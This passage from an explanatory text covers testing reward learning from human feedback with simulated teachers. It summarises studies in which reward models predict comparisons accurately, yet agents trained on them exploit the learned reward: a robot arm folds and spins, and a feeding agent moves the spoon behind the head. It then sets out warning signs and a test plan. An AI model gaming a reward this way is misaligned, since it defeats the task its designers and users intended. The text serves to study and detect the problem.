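Bignold and colleagues propose a general method: build a model of the teacher, connect it to the agent in the role that a person would have, and repeat the training while changing one or more of the teacher's traits. They list seven:

- how accurate the teacher is
- how often she is available
- whether her aims drift
- whether she leans towards praise or blame
- what preconceptions she has
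- how much of the task she knows
- how quickly she responds

They also adopt three principles from research on spoken dialogue systems. A simulated teacher should do only what a real one would do, should be able to do everything a real one might do, and should vary as people do instead of always behaving like the average person. A B-Pref teacher with only one flaw makes results easy to interpret but does not meet the second principle.

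In their example, a car in Mountain Car received +1 for accelerating in the direction it was already moving and −1 for accelerating in the opposite direction. They simulated 36 teachers by varying the accuracy and availability of feedback from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points, and each teacher trained 100 agents. Performance dropped most when accuracy fell to 40%, where the teacher was wrong more often than right. A small amount of accurate feedback helped a lot, and each further increase helped less.

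However, Bignold and colleagues added this feedback to the environment reward, so their results apply to reward shaping. To test reward replacement, the designer has to remove the environment reward from training and use it only for scoring. A simulated teacher also needs at least part of a solution to the task, so the designer often has to test on a simpler task and hope that the result holds for the intended one.

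### Why accurate predictions can produce a bad agent

Suppose a robot has 1,000 possible behaviours, and a reward model ranks 999 of them correctly but puts the worst one at the top. About 2 in 1,000 random pairs include that behaviour, so the model predicts 99.8% of comparisons correctly. But an agent that maximises the predicted reward chooses the worst behaviour every time. Average accuracy over test pairs can therefore be high even when the agent's regret is large, because regret depends on the behaviour that the model ranks highest.

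Tien and colleagues found this in three simulated robot tasks. For each task, they trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons from a perfect simulated teacher, then trained agents on the learned reward and on the true reward.

| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
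| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the bad agent folded its arm and spun. The learned reward gave it 45.0 points and the good agent 3.4, although their true rewards were −42.7 and −5.6.

In the feeding task, almost all the training clips showed the spoon in front of the person's face. From there, moving it towards the back of the head also brought it closer to the mouth, so the model could predict the comparisons well by rewarding movement in that direction. The model then gave even more reward for moving the spoon behind the head.

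Training moved the agent away from the behaviours that the reward model had learned from, as in other cases of over-optimisation. Tien and colleagues measured this with a standard distance between reward functions. They compared a reward model trained by a perfect teacher with one trained by a stochastic teacher that had mislabelled less than 3% of the comparisons. The stochastic teacher's model was closer to the true reward on the training data (0.136 against 0.165) but further from it on the states that trained agents visited (0.164 against 0.130).

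One remedy is to keep refitting the reward model as the agent changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this without new feedback, by giving more weight to old examples that resemble what the current agent does. The method improved language models on summarising and chat, but it cannot supply judgements of behaviour missing from the old examples.

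A reward model's accuracy gives some indication of how well a policy trained on it will perform. Wen, Lou and colleagues built ten language reward models with different shares of reversed labels, and used each in turn as the ground truth for judging the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and the trained policy's score was 0.75 when the policy picked the best of several responses and 0.61 with reinforcement learning. But policies trained on equally accurate models could perform quite differently. For reinforcement learning, the most informative test compared very good responses with middling ones.

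*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) studies tasks where training a policy would take a lot of resources, so it instead checks whether the learned and true rewards rank a large, diverse set of trajectories in the same way. This check could miss a single overrated behaviour like the one among the 1,000. Agents that imitate demonstrations have a similar problem. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), the configuration with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations did worst on a real robot arm. The paper recommends using this error to find broken training runs, but not to choose between trained agents.

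### Warning signs that a program can compute

The clearest warning sign is predicted human reward that rises while task performance falls, as Knox and Stone saw in Mountain Car. To detect it, the designer has to measure task performance at regular intervals during training. If no such measure exists, the designer can show the teacher new clips of the current agent. If the reward model predicts that she will approve of 95% of them and she approves of only 70%, the agent has probably found behaviour that the model overrates. This test does not catch behaviour that the teacher herself overrates.

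A program can also measure disagreement. If a teacher errs independently with probability $p$, two of her yes-or-no judgements of the same clip differ with probability

$$D = 2p(1-p)$$

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), citing earlier work, puts disagreement between human labellers at around 25%. If all of this disagreement came from independent mistakes, each labeller would be wrong about 15% of the time, but some of it will be differences in taste.

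To check whether a teacher's standards have changed, the program can show her the first day's clips again weeks later. If her judgments match her earlier ones 90% of the time within a day but only 70% after a month, the early feedback no longer reflects what she wants.

Another possible warning sign is that the agent's behaviour has moved far from the behaviour the teacher judged. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the two sets of behaviour and used it to estimate the KL divergence between them. In the feeding task, the divergence rose from 4.7 with a perfect teacher to 13.2 with a stochastic one. In one version of the reaching task, it fell slightly, from 7.4 to 6.7, so a low divergence doesn't prove that the agent is safe.

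When there are few states and each action always has the same result, a program can search the learned reward for positive circuits:

1. Draw an arrow for each action, from the state where the agent takes it to the state it leads to, and label it with the predicted human reward.
2. Give every state a total of 0.
3. For each arrow, add its reward to the total of the state it starts from. If the result is higher than the total of the state it leads to, replace that total.
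4. Repeat step 3 once for every state. If any total still rises in the last round, the reward contains a positive circuit.

If there is no such circuit, going round a loop never adds to a total, so the totals stop rising. This search is a version of the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard way to find paths in a network. For a maze of 30 squares with four moves each, it needs only 3,600 comparisons. In the corridor, the teacher with unequal error rates gives an average of −0.4 for stepping left from square 4 and 0.8 for stepping back, so the search finds a loop that gains 0.4 each time round.

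A positive circuit does not always trap the agent, so the next step is to compute the best policy for the learned reward and check whether it reaches the goal. A robot in a real building has too many states for this computation, but the designer can let the trained agent run much longer than a task normally takes and see whether it keeps returning to the same places.

### A test plan for a small task

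Suppose a mail robot has to reach the post room on a floor of 30 squares, and learns only from a teacher who says "good" or "bad" after each move. In a hidden test, the robot starts from ten different squares and passes only if it delivers the mail from every one in at most 1.5 times the fewest possible steps.

The designer tests these simulated teachers:

| Teacher | Share of judgements that are wrong |
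|---|---|
| Makes random errors | 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% |
| Praises every move within a few squares of the post room | About 10% |
| Wrongly believes a door is locked, and punishes every move towards it | About 10% |

The random error rates range from below to above the 15% estimated from human disagreement. The teacher who praises everything near the post room is based on an experiment in *STAIR* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2025). People saw pairs of clips from expert runs in which a robot arm opened a window, and were asked which clip did more to achieve the task. They tended to prefer clips from later in the run. The teacher with the locked door has a false belief about the environment. Both biased teachers are wrong about as often as the teacher with 10% random errors, so comparing them with that teacher shows how much harm the pattern of their errors does.

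Each teacher gives 100, 300 or 1,000 judgements. There are 120 actions to judge, four moves in each of 30 squares, so 100 judgements can't cover them all, while 1,000 allow about eight per action. Six teachers and three numbers of judgements give 18 settings.

B-Pref uses ten training runs per setting, which is too few to rule out occasional failures. If a share $f$ of runs fail, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-f)^n$. Ten successes out of ten are therefore consistent, at the 95% level, with a failure rate of up to 26%. With 60 successes out of 60, the limit is just under 5%. Sixty runs in each of 18 settings would take 1,080 runs, which is practical for a task this small.

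For each setting, the designer records the share of agents that fail, the average score relative to agents trained on the hidden reward, the predicted human reward, and whether each warning sign appeared. Comparing the warning signs with the failures shows how many failures the designer would have detected without the hidden measure.

The average score can hide rare failures. B-Pref and *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) report the *interquartile mean*, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs. This makes comparisons between algorithms more stable, but if two of ten agents fail completely, the interquartile mean leaves them out.

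Before the test, the designer decides which settings the agent has to pass, for example up to 20% random errors with 1,000 judgements. In those settings, the designer stops testing at the first agent that fails and does not rely on the system. Even a system with a failure rate of 1% would fail a given setting 45% of the time over 60 runs. In the other settings, the designer completes all 60 runs to show where agents start to fail. After any change to the algorithm, the designer repeats the whole test with new random seeds.

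The agent will probably fail with at least one of the biased teachers, since it has no other source of information. The designer can still learn from that failure which mistakes to look for when choosing and training real teachers.

### What only studies with people can show

A simulated teacher makes only the mistakes its programmer thought of. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), agents learned Atari games from 5,500 human comparisons each. Most performed about as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the same number of perfect simulated comparisons. Often they performed about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer simulated comparisons. The paper suggests three possible reasons: people made mistakes, different people judged by different standards, and they worked at an uneven pace, which concentrated their judgements on a few parts of the game.

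In the game Qbert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. The simulated teacher could not have this problem because it used the true reward instead of watching clips.

Only tests with human teachers can show whether teachers notice that something has gone wrong and how they respond. The frog's and the dog's trainers reacted differently to looping, and a programmer would not have known which reaction to simulate.

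Most of the published studies are small and short. Nine people trained the Bowling agents, and one researcher trained the COACH robot. The museum study was much larger, but its sessions were no longer than the Bowling ones. Its sessions in the frog's first maze lasted at most about four minutes. Cobot learned from its users for months, but it was one agent with no comparison group.

Such short sessions cannot show what happens when a teacher gets tired after a month or when the council changes its rules. Small groups also leave failure rates very uncertain. Even if all ten people in a group train a successful agent, one in four teachers overall could still fail.

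Bignold and colleagues suggest building simulated teachers from the results of human trials. The designer could ask people to judge moves with known correct answers, find the patterns in their mistakes, and use those patterns in the simulation instead of guessing at the bias. But recorded judgements cannot change in response to a new agent, so the final test still needs live teachers, and it needs to run for about as long as the agent will keep learning from them.
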